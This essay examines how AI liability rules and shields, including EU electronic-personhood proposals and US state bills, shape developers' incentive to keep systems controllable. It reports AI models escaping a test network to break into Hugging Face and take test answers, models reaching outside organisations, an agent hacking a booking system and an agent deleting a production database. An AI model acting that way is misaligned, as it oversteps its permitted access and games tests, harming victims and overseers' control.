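# Liability shields and developers' incentive to keep AI systems controllable

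## Who pays when an autonomous system causes harm

Liability is the legal duty to pay for a harm. When an AI system acting largely on its own injures somebody, that duty can only fall on a person or a company, because the law treats the system as property, which cannot own anything, owe anything or be sued. A liability shield is any rule that stops the injured person from recovering some or all of the loss from the developer, the firm that built and trained the system. Shareholders and vaccine makers have long had such shields. Some proposals would now give AI developers one, in some versions by letting the AI system hold money and be liable for its own accidents. The usual worry is that a developer who no longer pays for accidents will spend less on keeping its systems controllable, or will even give up control on purpose. Controllability means how far people can monitor, limit, correct,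 withdraw or shut down a system once it is running.

### Following one bill

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI (2026), its staff were testing how well the models could hack. They had left off the filters that block such behaviour in OpenAI's public products and confined the models to a test network without direct internet access. Although no employee told them to, the models found a way out and took answers to the test from Hugging Face's production database.

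Hugging Face, the victim, bore the first costs. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes teams responding around the clock and reconstructing what had happened from a log of more than 17,000 recorded events. A victim bears its own losses unless someone else agrees to cover them or is made to. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to build cyber defences, and for a public record of everything the agents did. The $100 million figure is not an estimate of the damage. *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had agreed to neither request by 27 July. Delangue has said he has no plans to sue.

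A claim against OpenAI would most likely be for negligence, according to the experts in Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*. Negligence covers only harm that reasonable care would have prevented. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from the Singapore government agency IMDA, explains that a claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it, and so caused a loss that was not too remote. OpenAI could answer that it had isolated the test and that nobody could have foreseen the escape, but each new incident makes it harder to argue that an escape was unforeseeable. California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state alleges that company officials told the state of more than 80 losses of control during testing, according to Smalley's *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (2026).

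California's Assembly Bill 316 bars the autonomy defence, the argument that a defendant is not liable because the system acted on its own. Defendants can still argue, for instance, that their conduct did not cause the injury or that others share the blame.

Hugging Face could also sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking statute, which gives a civil claim to anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, think recklessness is a plausible charge where a company disables a model's safeguards and leaves it some route to outside networks. But the provision they rely on requires that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorization, and no court has decided how to assess intention when a program breaks in. They advise companies to write down a risk assessment before every such test, since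 the record can serve as a defence. This is sensible advice for a client, but it means a fault-based rule can end up encouraging documentation that does not make the test environment more secure.

Hugging Face has not sued OpenAI, but others have. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that in September a public interest law group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, asked a California court for an injunction that would push OpenAI to change how it develops its models. The state's own suit also seeks court orders, as well as restitution and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total $200,000 per defendant, so the orders would probably worry OpenAI more than the fine. OpenAI has replied that the suit singles it out for a challenge every major lab has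 identified.

In this case OpenAI was both the developer and the deployer, the firm that puts a system to use. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler points out that none of the incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and a British government institute disclosed that summer seems to have happened in ordinary commercial use. Suppose instead that a wholesaler rents a model to handle its orders, and the agent wrecks a supplier's network. The supplier would have good reason to seek compensation from the wholesaler first. Blaming the AI system has not worked for deployers. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites Moffatt v Air Canada, in which a Canadian tribunal in 2024 rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reasons that a deployer that can configure, constrain and terminate an agent probably controls it in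 the legal sense. The wholesaler's contract may let it pass the loss back to the developer, but the supplier is not a party to that contract and, as IMDA notes, generally cannot enforce it.

Users may also have to pay. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian who asked his agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped another person. According to *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026), by Anirban Mukherjee and Hannah Chang, tort law, the law of civil wrongs, considers how far the user controlled the output and what the developer could foresee. Someone who has ChatGPT draft a faulty contract will probably bear the loss himself. The Australian asked only for a place in a class, and the agent chose to break into the system, so he can deny control while the developer denies foresight. Mukherjee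 and Chang's *Operational Agency* (2026) says that autonomy then shields user, deployer and developer alike. No legislature designed that shield, and a statute like California's can remove part of it.

Whoever is liable will look to an insurer but may not be covered. Many older business policies cover AI losses only because their wording never mentions AI. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports that since January 2026 American insurers have had standard clauses for excluding generative AI from general liability policies, and that regulators have approved over 80% of such forms. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions and found that insurers' treatment differs from one AI risk to another. Some insurers advertise cover for a model whose performance decays, others for liability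 from autonomous systems. The comparison relies on insurers' public statements, which may differ from what they pay on a claim. Where no insurer pays and the liable firm cannot, the victim bears the loss.

### Liability without fault

Strict liability is liability for harm whether or not the defendant was careless. The standard example is blasting with dynamite, because debris can land somewhere unexpected however careful the crew is. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* would put advanced AI in the same class. Under the English rule in Rylands v Fletcher, a landowner pays when something hazardous and unusual escapes from the land, and UK Human Rights Blog's *Leaky sandboxes and bursting reservoirs* (2026) asks whether the rule might cover an escaped AI agent. The same post raises vicarious liability, which makes an employer pay for an employee's wrongs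 even if the employer was not at fault. eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* says OpenAI would be liable if a human employee had broken into Hugging Face. It is not settled whether courts will extend that rule to software. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios he doubts that American courts would hold AI makers strictly liable under present law so long as judges regard the technology as good for society.

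Product liability makes a maker or commercial seller pay for harm that a defective product causes. Super Lawyers' *Liability and Risk Management* treats it as a prominent form of strict liability. It developed around physical goods, and the standard American summary of the case law still refers to tangible property, so it is hard to apply to software. In the European Union, a new product liability directive, due to take effect in December 2026, will make it easier to bring claims over defective commercial AI software.

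Under any of these rules, it is hard for an outsider to prove what went wrong inside an agent. Ramakrishnan, in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, proposes borrowing a doctrine from product liability so that a case could go to a jury without further evidence of carelessness when a model behaves much as a human criminal would.

The liability rule affects a developer's incentive to keep its system controllable. Under negligence, a developer pays only if a court finds its precautions inadequate, so it has most reason to take the precautions a court will look for. Under strict liability, it pays for every accident, so it also has reason to take precautions no court would have thought of, or to run a risky system less often.

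### Paying victims and preventing harm

Liability compensates the victim and puts the cost of an accident on a party that could have prevented it, which gives that party a reason to try. The lawyers in IMDA's working group listed compensation and deterrence as separate aims, alongside accountability and leaving room for innovation. In *Liability Rules for AI-Related Harm*, Li, Faure and Havu (2022) emphasize deterrence. They argue that as long as AI systems are not fully autonomous, liability rules should give the people involved an incentive to reduce the cost of accidents.

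Insurance compensates victims, but it can also create moral hazard, where developers take less care because someone else bears the loss. *Acting with AI* (2026) warns of this risk when insurance is used alone, and favors keeping liability tied to measures such as checking that an agent's constraints work. Moral hazard also matters to insurers. Leung and colleagues list its absence among six conditions for an insurable risk. IMDA's group feared that strict liability itself could create moral hazard, presumably because users who never pay have less reason to monitor their agents.

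### What control consists of, and what it costs

Controlling a running system depends on fairly mundane engineering, and monitoring is the most basic part. *When AI agents go rogue and breach security* (Martin, 2026) describes a model that mistook a real company for the fictional target of a practice exercise and took several hundred rows of customer data. Neither the company nor the lab noticed for three months. Logs let people reconstruct what a system did, as Hugging Face's staff did. They are also evidence in any later lawsuit, so a developer who fears being sued has reasons both to keep good logs and to avoid keeping them.

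Limits on an AI system's permissions have to actually block access. Cohen and colleagues report that Anthropic had told its models they had no internet access during some tests, but a misconfiguration had left the test environments connected, and the models got into three organizations' systems. Reversibility also matters. IMDA mentions a coding agent that deleted a company's production database despite safeguards. Backups would make such a mistake less damaging, and requiring a person to approve every deletion would make it rarer.

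The last resort is to withdraw the model or shut it down. After the break-in, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research prototype involved and cut off researchers' access to it, which was possible because OpenAI had never released the prototype. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) explains that once a developer has put a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) online for free download, recalling the model is nearly impossible, and users can sometimes remove its guardrails. Publishing weights therefore permanently gives up some control, though developers have many reasons to publish that are unrelated to liability.

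Keeping AI systems controllable costs money for engineers and for the computing power that monitoring uses. It also takes time. OpenAI said its new infrastructure controls came "at the cost of research velocity", but didn't say how much. Controls can also limit capability, since an agent that must wait for approval or cannot reach the internet is less useful. *The Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for AI agents that trade on a blockchain, objects to making an agent's human sponsor fully liable because sponsors would then keep tight control and limit what agents can do, which someone worried about safety would see as the purpose of the rule.

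### Four kinds of shield

Legal personhood would allow an AI system to own property and be sued, an idea the European Parliament suggested for robots in 2017. The victim would collect from whatever the system owns, and the developer could lose the money it had put into the system and the income it expected from it. If the system had too few assets to pay for the harm it caused, it would be judgment-proof, and the victim would bear the remaining loss. Mukherjee and Chang note that Idaho and Utah have passed laws against AI personhood.

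A capped fund or pool collects contributions from developers and pays victims up to a ceiling. How much a developer stands to lose then depends on the pool's rules. With experience rating, the pool sets each member's contribution by its own accident record. With a right of recourse, the pool can pay the victim and then recover the money from whoever caused the harm. Without either rule, a developer contributes the same amount however much harm its systems cause.

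A no-fault scheme pays victims without proof that anyone was careless, but they usually give up the right to sue in return. The developer pays at most a levy, which may or may not depend on its safety record. It also avoids a court inquiry into what it knew and did. Victims may care about that inquiry, since Delangue's first demand of OpenAI was for the record of the agents' actions.

Outright immunity bars the victim's claim without providing another source of compensation, so the victim or the victim's insurer pays. Unless the immunity also covers public enforcement, the developer still faces penalties and injunctions like those California is seeking. It can also lose customers.

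Moving the cost of accidents off the developer may lead it to spend less on controllability than it would under ordinary liability, or to give up control it could have kept, even if victims are fully compensated. For example, if an accident would do $100 million of damage, and a monitoring system that costs $1 million a year cuts the yearly chance of that accident from 3% to 1%, a developer liable for the whole loss saves $2 million a year in expected damages by buying the system. If a pool funded by flat contributions pays victims in full instead, the developer saves nothing by buying it. Victims are still fully compensated, but more people will be harmed if the developer therefore goes without the system.

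A liability shield can remove only the deterrence that ordinary liability already provides, and that deterrence is incomplete. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls it unclear whether existing rules suit general-purpose AI, partly because outsiders struggle to trace a harm to a particular design choice and developers do not publish everything about how they manage risk.

Developers would deliberately give up control of an AI system only under a rule that made them liable because they had control; low liability alone would not be enough. Roman law had a similar rule for slave owners, as Mukherjee and Chang recount. A master could let a slave manage a fund, called the *peculium*. The master owed creditors the full amount for any deal the slave made on his direct orders, but no more than the fund was worth for deals the slave made in managing it. A master who wanted to limit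 his losses therefore had a reason to stop giving orders.

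## The European Parliament's proposal for electronic persons

In its resolution *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* of 16 February 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to study whether the most sophisticated robots might, in the long run, become "electronic persons", themselves responsible for making good any damage they caused. The arrangement would resemble the Roman *peculium*, the property a master let a slave manage, which was often all the slave's creditors could claim.

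The resolution did not change the law. The Commission proposes EU legislation and can refuse a request from Parliament if it gives reasons, according to Parliament's press release (European Parliament, 2017). The release gives the vote as 396 to 123, with 85 abstentions. An official summary, also called *Civil law rules on robotics* (2017), gives it as 451 to 138, with 20 abstentions. The majority was large on either count, but Parltrack, a website that follows Parliament's files, lists separate votes on several of the passages about robots' autonomy, so some members probably disagreed with how the resolution described the problem as well as with the solution it proposed.

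An earlier draft offered electronic persons "specific rights and obligations". According to *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights* (2020), Parliament reworded the proposal after a backlash from experts. The final text mentions only the obligation to pay for damage. Mady Delvaux, the Luxembourg social democrat who drafted the proposal, did not expect electronic personality to come soon. Future Timeline's *EU considers “electronic personhood” for robots* (2017) also reports that the Legal Affairs Committee voted 17 to two that January, with two abstentions.

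### The gap Parliament saw

Parliament set out the problem in the resolution's recitals, the lettered paragraphs that give the reasons for it. It argued that the more autonomous a robot is, the less sense it makes to regard it as a simple tool of its manufacturer, owner or user (recital AB). Existing rules covered accidents that a court could trace to a particular person who could have foreseen and avoided them (recital AD). Parliament thought these rules would no longer identify who has to pay once a robot makes its own decisions (recital AF). It saw the same difficulty in contract law, because a machine might choose its own trading partners and negotiate the terms.

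Parliament did not expect product liability to fill the gap either. The EU's 1985 directive required the victim to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them (recital AH). A robot that learns from its own experience might also behave in ways nobody could foresee (recital AI). Suppose a delivery robot works properly when it is sold, but after a year of learning the local streets it starts cutting across a cycle path and knocks down a cyclist. The cyclist would struggle to show that the robot was defective when the manufacturer sold it, or that anyone had been careless since.

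The gap was narrower than recital AF suggests. In recital AD, Parliament itself acknowledged that manufacturers, operators, owners or users could be strictly liable for what a robot does, and strict liability does not depend on foresight. In 2018 the Commission set up an independent panel, the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies. Its report, *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019), found that national laws in the EU gave victims at least basic protection. The panel was more worried about cases in which a victim has a claim in principle but cannot prove it, or cannot afford to.

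### The shield in paragraph 59

In paragraph 59 of the resolution, Parliament listed the solutions it wanted the Commission to consider. Producers or owners could be required to insure their robots, as car owners insure their cars. A compensation fund could pay victims whether or not insurance covered their losses. The fund could cover all autonomous robots or a single category, and contributors could pay once, when a robot went on the market, or periodically during its life. A public register would link each robot to its fund, so that anyone dealing with the robot could look up the contributors and the limits of the fund's liability for property damage. The last option, in paragraph 59(f), was electronic personhood, which drew most of the later controversy.

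Paragraph 59(c) would do more for a developer. It would let "the manufacturer, the programmer, the owner or the user" benefit from limited liability if they contributed to a compensation fund or jointly took out insurance. This is a direct liability shield because it reduces what the manufacturer itself owes. A legislature could enact it without creating a new kind of legal person or waiting for more sophisticated robots.

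Electronic personhood, by contrast, does not necessarily shield anyone. Paragraph 59(f) would make the robot liable, but its wording does not release the manufacturer. If victims could sue both, they would have an additional defendant. Personhood would protect the developer only if the law also barred or limited claims against the people behind the robot, and Parliament left that open.

The fund's effect on safety would depend heavily on how manufacturers pay into it. Suppose a manufacturer sells 10,000 delivery robots and pays a one-off €100 for each into a fund, which frees it from any further liability for property damage. Two years later, its engineers find a fault that will cause €2 million of such damage unless they send out an update costing €500,000. With full liability, the manufacturer saves €1.5 million by sending the update. With the fund, it has already paid its €1 million and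 owes nothing for the damage, so its only financial reason to send the update is the customers it might otherwise lose. Periodic contributions could restore the incentive if manufacturers with worse accident records paid more. Parliament asked the Commission to compare one-off with periodic payments, but did not ask for contributions that depend on safety. The effects of such contributions can be studied in existing insurance pools.

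### Provisions that favoured control

Elsewhere in the resolution, however, Parliament called it essential to guarantee that humans have control over intelligent machines at all times (paragraph 3). Read literally, this would forbid developers from giving up control, whatever the liability rule, but Parliament attached no penalty.

Under paragraph 52, whatever solution the Commission chose was not to restrict the damages people could recover for harm other than property damage merely because a non-human agent had caused it. Someone who lost a leg to a robot could therefore still claim full compensation. But the paragraph does not settle who would pay, and if the money came from the fund, the manufacturer might still lose no more than its contribution.

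Paragraph 56 bears more directly on incentives. Parliament wanted a trainer's responsibility to increase with the robot's autonomy, its capacity to learn and the length of its training. A developer could not then reduce its liability by building a more independent machine, whereas under the *peculium* the master owed less when he gave no orders. But Parliament also warned against confusing skills that come from training with skills a robot learns on its own, and a developer facing a claim would have an incentive to attribute the harmful behaviour to the robot's own learning. Parliament added that, for the time being, responsibility had to lie with a human and not a robot.

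The annex includes a model licence in which Parliament told designers to build in "obvious opt-out mechanisms (kill switches)" and to make sure that people could reconstruct a robot's decisions afterwards. It also includes a code of conduct for engineers, which describes reversibility, the ability to undo an action, as a necessary condition of controllability. But the code was voluntary, and the kill switches only had to be consistent with reasonable design objectives. The limited liability in paragraph 59(c) did not depend on any of these measures, so a manufacturer that paid into the fund would have qualified even without a kill switch.

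Parliament was also less committed to the shields than to insurance. The annex lists what the requested directive should contain. On liability, it includes compulsory insurance, which the producer might have to buy, and a fund for uninsured losses. It does not include limited liability for contributors or electronic personhood, which remained ideas for the Commission to study.

### The objections

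The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), which advises the EU institutions on behalf of employers, workers and civil society, made the earliest objection based on incentives. It adopted its opinion, *Artificial Intelligence* (2017), on 31 May, three and a half months after the resolution. In a position paper of January 2019 based on its opinions, the EESC opposed any form of legal personality for robots or AI because it would "hollow out the preventive remedial effect of liability law". It saw a risk of moral hazard in both developing and using AI, as well as opportunities for abuse. It gave no example of abuse, but an obvious one is a firm putting its riskiest system into an electronic person with almost no money.

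This is the simplest form of the worry about controllability, and it applies at least as well to paragraph 59(c) as to electronic personhood. A manufacturer whose liability is capped at its contribution has the same reason to spend less on monitoring whether or not its robot is a legal person. The Committee's argument also assumes that the robot's liability would replace the developer's. If both were liable, liability law would lose little of its preventive effect.

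Before Parliament voted, Out-Law covered a study report that rejected legal personality for robots, partly because other systems would compensate victims far more effectively. The report also argued on philosophical grounds that treating a thing without life or consciousness as a person would blur the line between humans and machines and eventually demote humans.

The best-known protest was a 2018 open letter asking the Commission not to create an electronic legal person. Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois, wrote it, according to a signatory's account on the RENFORCE Blog (2018). TechSPARK's *Bristol AI experts say rights for robots could be dangerous for humanity* (2018) dates the letter to 5 April and puts the number of signatories at 156; it had reached 220 by the time UP' Magazine wrote about the letter. The signatories included roboticists, lawyers, doctors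 and ethicists. Cuddy's *Robot rights violate human rights, experts warn EU* (2018) reports that they called the plan "nonsensical and non-pragmatic".

The signatories objected partly on technical grounds. They thought science fiction had led Parliament to overvalue what robots could do. The Irish Times' *Robotics experts tell EU to stop relying on science fiction* quotes them as saying that Parliament had only "a superficial understanding" of robots' unpredictability and capacity to learn. Their assessment may have been fair in 2018, but the Hugging Face break-in has since weakened the argument.

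Their legal argument does not depend on how capable the machines are. They wrote that Parliament could not model a robot's legal status on that of a company, because natural persons represent and direct a company. This is a good reason to ask who would manage an electronic person's money and answer its lawsuits, but it does not show that the status is impossible, since a law could require human managers and shareholders for robots too. Such a requirement would raise the question of what the robot's own legal personality adds.

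### The car that pays for its own accidents

The Expert Group concluded in November 2019 that autonomous systems did not need legal personality for liability purposes. Its members argued that even harm from fully autonomous technology can generally be traced to risks that existing people or companies are responsible for. Where it can't, they preferred new laws aimed at individuals to a new category of person. They accepted that a legal person could in theory have obligations and no rights, which is roughly what Parliament's final wording describes. But they thought such a person would be of no practical use, because it would need assets to pay damages.

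To show the difficulty, the experts imagined a fully autonomous car that is liable for its own accidents in place of its operator. Victims would receive money only if someone paid to insure the car or gave it assets of its own. In both cases, the experts asked who that someone would be.

Suppose the car has €1 million and causes a crash that does €3 million of harm. The victims collect the €1 million and are €2 million short, so the car's legal personality has acted as a cap on liability. They have a strong incentive to claim the rest from whoever benefits from the car's operation. The experts expected such claims, which they called "piercing the electronic veil", because creditors of companies have long tried to collect from the owners. If the car instead has €3 million, as much as existing liability and insurance rules would have provided, the victims are fully compensated, but the car's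 legal personality has made no difference.

The experts' argument is hard to answer on compensation but less complete on incentives. Even if a car has enough money to cover claims, its manufacturer has less reason to take care when the car's owner pays a flat premium and the insurer has no recourse against the manufacturer. If the car has too little money, the manufacturer's incentive depends on how often attempts to pierce the veil succeed. The experts predicted that people would make such attempts but did not predict the results, and the best evidence on those comes from company law.

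The Expert Group instead proposed strict liability for the operator of technologies that typically threaten significant harm to others, such as vehicles and drones in public places. It defined the operator as the person who controls the risk and benefits from the operation. There can be more than one operator. For example, the owner of a self-driving car decides when and where to travel, while the company that supplies its maps and software updates decides how it drives. The group would have placed strict liability on whichever had more control over the risk. It observed that as a system becomes more autonomous, updating its algorithms may matter more than switching it on.

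Producers would also have had to monitor their products after sale and, where proportionate, build in logging. They would have been strictly liable for defects that appeared after sale, as long as they still controlled the updates. If the logs were missing, or the victim could not get reasonable access to them, a court would have presumed whatever the logs should have helped to prove, unless the defendant showed otherwise. A developer who feared lawsuits would therefore have had much less to gain from keeping poor records.

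In *The Expert Group's Report on Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholars Andrea Bertolini and Francesca Episcopo (2021) argue that the group dismissed personhood too absolutely. They agree that machines are objects and that nothing about their nature makes them responsible. But they point out that companies are not persons by nature either, that the law treats them as persons because it is useful, and that doing the same for particular kinds of technology could also be useful. A driverless car accident might involve the manufacturer, a software provider, a road manager and the owner, and working out how much each is liable for can cost more than a small claim is worth. If the machine were a registered legal entity with minimum capital, disclosure duties and perhaps insurance, the victim could sue it alone. Those who built and ran the machine would hold shares in the entity,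 receive its income and bear its losses in proportion.

The criticism is a little unfair to the experts, who said only that there was "currently no need" for personhood and left room for it if it ever helped the law cope. But the proposal answers their question about who would provide the money, and it gives the developer something to lose, in proportion to its stake. A developer with 40% of the shares bears €400,000 of a €1 million loss. It might not pay for a €500,000 safety measure alone, even if the measure would prevent the loss and so benefit the shareholders as a group. The entity could pay for the measure itself, provided its managers know enough about the system to ask for it. If losses exceeded the entity's capital and insurance, victims would not be fully compensated, as with the underfunded car. Bertolini and Episcopo do not recommend personhood as the general rule, and overall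 they prefer strict liability for a clearly identified party who benefits from the technology and controls its risks.

### What the EU did next

Parliament changed course on 20 October 2020, when it adopted a resolution that said AI systems did not need legal personality and attached a complete draft regulation. *Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, a later survey of the field, considers this text much more mature than the 2017 one. Parliament wanted operators to be liable for damage from high-risk AI, for example in medical care or self-driving cars, as The Nomad Today's *EU Parliament recommends stricter liability rules for AI operators* reported. The draft would have barred the autonomy defence, as California now does, but it kept a partial shield by capping an operator's strict liability at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage.

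The Commission did not take up that draft. In September 2022 it proposed two directives, one on AI liability and one to replace the 1985 product liability directive. Table.Media's *Commission revises liability rules* (2022) gives the example of a self-steering street sweeper that rams a baby carriage and injures the infant. The mother does not know whether to blame the maker of the AI, the maker of the sensors, the fleet operator or the utility company that ordered the cleaning, and she cannot look inside the software to find out. The AI liability directive would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI did, but the mother would still have had to show that somebody was at fault.

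In its opinion on the *Artificial intelligence liability directive*, the EESC approved of the balance between victims and developers and asked the Commission to closely monitor insurance for AI liability. The member states and Parliament never agreed on the text. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year. In July 2025, *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study for Parliament, again argued for a special strict liability rule.

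The EU did adopt the new product liability directive, in October 2024, as Directive 2024/2853. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive still governs older ones. The 1985 directive was unclear about whether software was a product. The new one treats software, including AI systems, as a product whether it runs on the buyer's device or in the cloud. It exempts free and open-source software that its developers supply outside any commercial activity.

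It also changes how long a manufacturer remains responsible. Under the old rules, a manufacturer could defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market, which is a natural defence for the maker of a system that learns. The new rules remove this defence if the defect comes from software, an update or the lack of an update needed for safety, as long as the product is still within the manufacturer's control. Control includes being able to supply updates, so a manufacturer that could have sent the update for the delivery robots is liable for the defect it left unrepaired. Courts must also consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it is defective.

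The directive also makes it easier for victims to prove their claims. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link where technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove. Member states can no longer cap a producer's total liability for a series of identical defective products, as the 1985 directive had allowed. The directive is more lenient to producers than the Expert Group was on one point, since in most cases a manufacturer can still argue that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect.

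Under the new directive, only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work, and the loss of data that they do not use professionally. A company whose servers an AI agent has broken into, as happened to Hugging Face, cannot claim under the directive and has to rely on national law. Because a manufacturer is responsible for later defects only while it controls the product, it could shorten that responsibility by selling a system it cannot update. This would be risky, since a court might well decide that a product nobody can repair was defective from the start.

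## The argument that shields weaken developers' control

The European critics of electronic personhood warned that liability law would prevent fewer accidents if robots had to pay for the accidents they caused. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the lawyers Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant developed the objection in *Of, for, and by the people* (2017), an article on Parliament's resolution. They agree that a legislature could make a machine a legal person and give it whatever rights and duties the legislature chose. But a duty does little for a victim who cannot enforce it, and they doubt that anyone could reliably enforce duties against a robot.

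### Defendants with nobody behind them

Their cautionary example is the International Tin Council, an organisation through which a group of states tried to corner the world market for tin. The Council ran up debts that it could not pay when the price of tin collapsed. Its creditors could not sue it in the English courts, and it had nothing for them to collect anyway. They turned to the member states, which had plenty of money, but in 1989 the House of Lords held that the debts were the Council's alone. The judges knew of no precedent or general principle for holding states liable for the debts of such an unusual entity. An electronic person would also be unusual, so courts might likewise find no basis for making those behind it compensate its victims.

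Bryson and her co-authors predict that, unless the law provides a way around the shield, people will build robots specifically for activities that carry a high legal risk. Brakel (2026), in *Should AIs be people too?*, similarly predicts that large companies could use AI entities the way they use foreign subsidiaries, letting the entities fail when risky decisions go wrong. He also points out that a developer can copy an AI system thousands of times overnight. He is worried about votes and free speech, but copying would also matter for liability. A firm could register every copy as a separate person with a small bank balance, so an accident would exhaust only one balance.

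Bryson and her co-authors expect piercing the veil to help less with robots than with companies. Judges rarely do it, and it requires someone behind the entity who directs it. An advanced robot might have no one directing it after its launch. The article is about victims and does not discuss how developers would respond. But a developer that wanted to avoid liability would, like the Roman master, have a reason to stop directing its robot, which is more alarming than a developer merely spending less on monitoring.

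A legislature could require the robot's creators to give it money, but once that money runs out, the victim has no other way to hold the robot responsible. A human who cannot pay may still have to apologise or go to prison. The law professor Sital Kalantry adds in *Legal Personhood of Potential People* (Kalantry, 2025) that nobody yet knows how much harm AI systems can do, and therefore how much money would be adequate, and that the developer will nearly always have more money than the system. She expects developers with a shield to take more risks and release products they have not properly checked. She also doubts that they need a shield to innovate, since they already attract enormous investment without one.

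Bryson and her co-authors concede that very careful planning might still produce an accountable electronic person, and a registered entity with human shareholders, like the one Bertolini and Episcopo describe, would at least have people behind it. The article mentions one existing rule that does the opposite of a shield. The US Defense Department's manual on the law of war places legal duties on the people who use a weapon, never on the weapon, and those duties may be greater when the weapon is more autonomous.

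### A model law that makes control a test of defect

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, turned the argument into draft legislation in July 2026. Its *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026) is a bill that any American state could adopt. Section 4(c) denies legal personhood to AI models and rules out the autonomy defence. The rest of the bill treats the most capable general-purpose models as products and their developers as manufacturers, so that existing product liability law applies to them.

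The bill's findings give a reason based on incentives. According to the findings, developers are in the best position to prevent harm because they have almost exclusive access to the design choices, training data, test results and control mechanisms that determine whether a model is reasonably safe. Yet they routinely use contracts to pass liability to customers, who have little ability to test or repair the model. The bill would void any contract term that requires another business to cover the developer's liability.

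Section 7(b) deals directly with controllability. A court deciding whether a model was defective would have to consider whether a person had a genuine capacity to understand, direct and countermand it, and so could have prevented the harm. The appropriate controls depend on how the model operates:

- A model that works interactively with a person should let that person approve each action or output.
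- A model that works under supervision should allow people to monitor it and intervene in real time.
- A model that works on its own within a bounded area should have limits built into its design, together with continuing monitoring, updates and a means of halting it.

The court would also consider whether people could have used the controls in practice. If an agent can delete a company's records in four seconds, a stop button that takes a minute to reach is unlikely to help the developer's case.

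Publishing a model's weights would not usually let the developer escape liability either. The bill has an exception for harm caused by a third party's substantial alteration of the model, but the developer has to prove that it applies. The exception also does not cover changes that the developer knew or should have known the release would make possible. A developer that publishes weights and later learns that users have removed the safeguards would struggle to argue that this was unforeseeable.

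A developer with too few assets to pay damages would still be judgment-proof, because the bill requires neither insurance nor a minimum amount of capital. But the bill makes it harder to become judgment-proof on purpose. Its definition of a developer includes any company with day-to-day managerial authority over the work, so a parent company that ran an underfunded subsidiary would be liable alongside it, though passive investors would not.

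A companion proposal, the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), would make developers strictly liable for catastrophes. Its summary describes failures too large for any victim, deployer or insurer to absorb. But a loss that large may also be more than the developer can pay, and raising the developer's liability beyond what it can pay gives it no further reason to take care.

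### The states that have banned AI personhood

Idaho passed the first American law against AI personhood in 2022, followed by North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Tennessee became the fourth state in April 2026 with Public Chapter 781, which excludes AI, algorithms, software and machines from the legal definition of a person, according to the bill-tracking site FastDemocracy. In *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026), Tony Rost counted nine states with such laws or bills.

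Some legislators have opposed AI personhood for reasons other than liability. Tammy Nichols, an Idaho legislator who supported that state's law, told Kalantry that it protected human rights, individual accountability and constitutional governance. She thought rights came from the Creator and that giving machines the standing of humans or companies would confuse the courts. In Utah, Representative Brooks argued that "a person is a person, and a tree is not". Utah's law covers land, weather, plants and atmospheric gases as well as AI, and Rost found three other states using its definitions. Kalantry concludes that both legislatures in effect measured personhood by human genetics, which cannot explain why both also kept it for companies. She still supports the result, because she thinks AI personhood would leave injured people without an adequate remedy.

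Liability was more central in Oklahoma. The bill's sponsor, Cody Maynard, wanted to prevent companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI", Rost reports. He also compared AI to a hammer, according to SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. The state House passed the bill by 94 to 2 in March 2026, but Oklahoma ended up with almost no new AI rules that year. Maynard hopes to bring back some of his ideas, according to HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026). In Missouri, the sponsor of a similar bill complained that the White House had intervened against it, The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* reported. In Kentucky, Representative Adrielle Camuel proposed a bill in September that would also stop people from using AI as a shield against criminal liability, according to James (2026), *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*.

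The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* is more detailed than the laws in force. Its sponsor, Republican Thaddeus Claggett, wants to keep humans firmly in control of machines, according to Fox News. The bill would declare AI systems nonsentient, bar them from owning property or managing companies, and void any attempt to hold them liable. Owners would have to oversee any system that could foreseeably affect people's welfare, property or safety, and inadequate supervision could count as negligence. Calling a system "aligned" would not by itself reduce anybody's liability.

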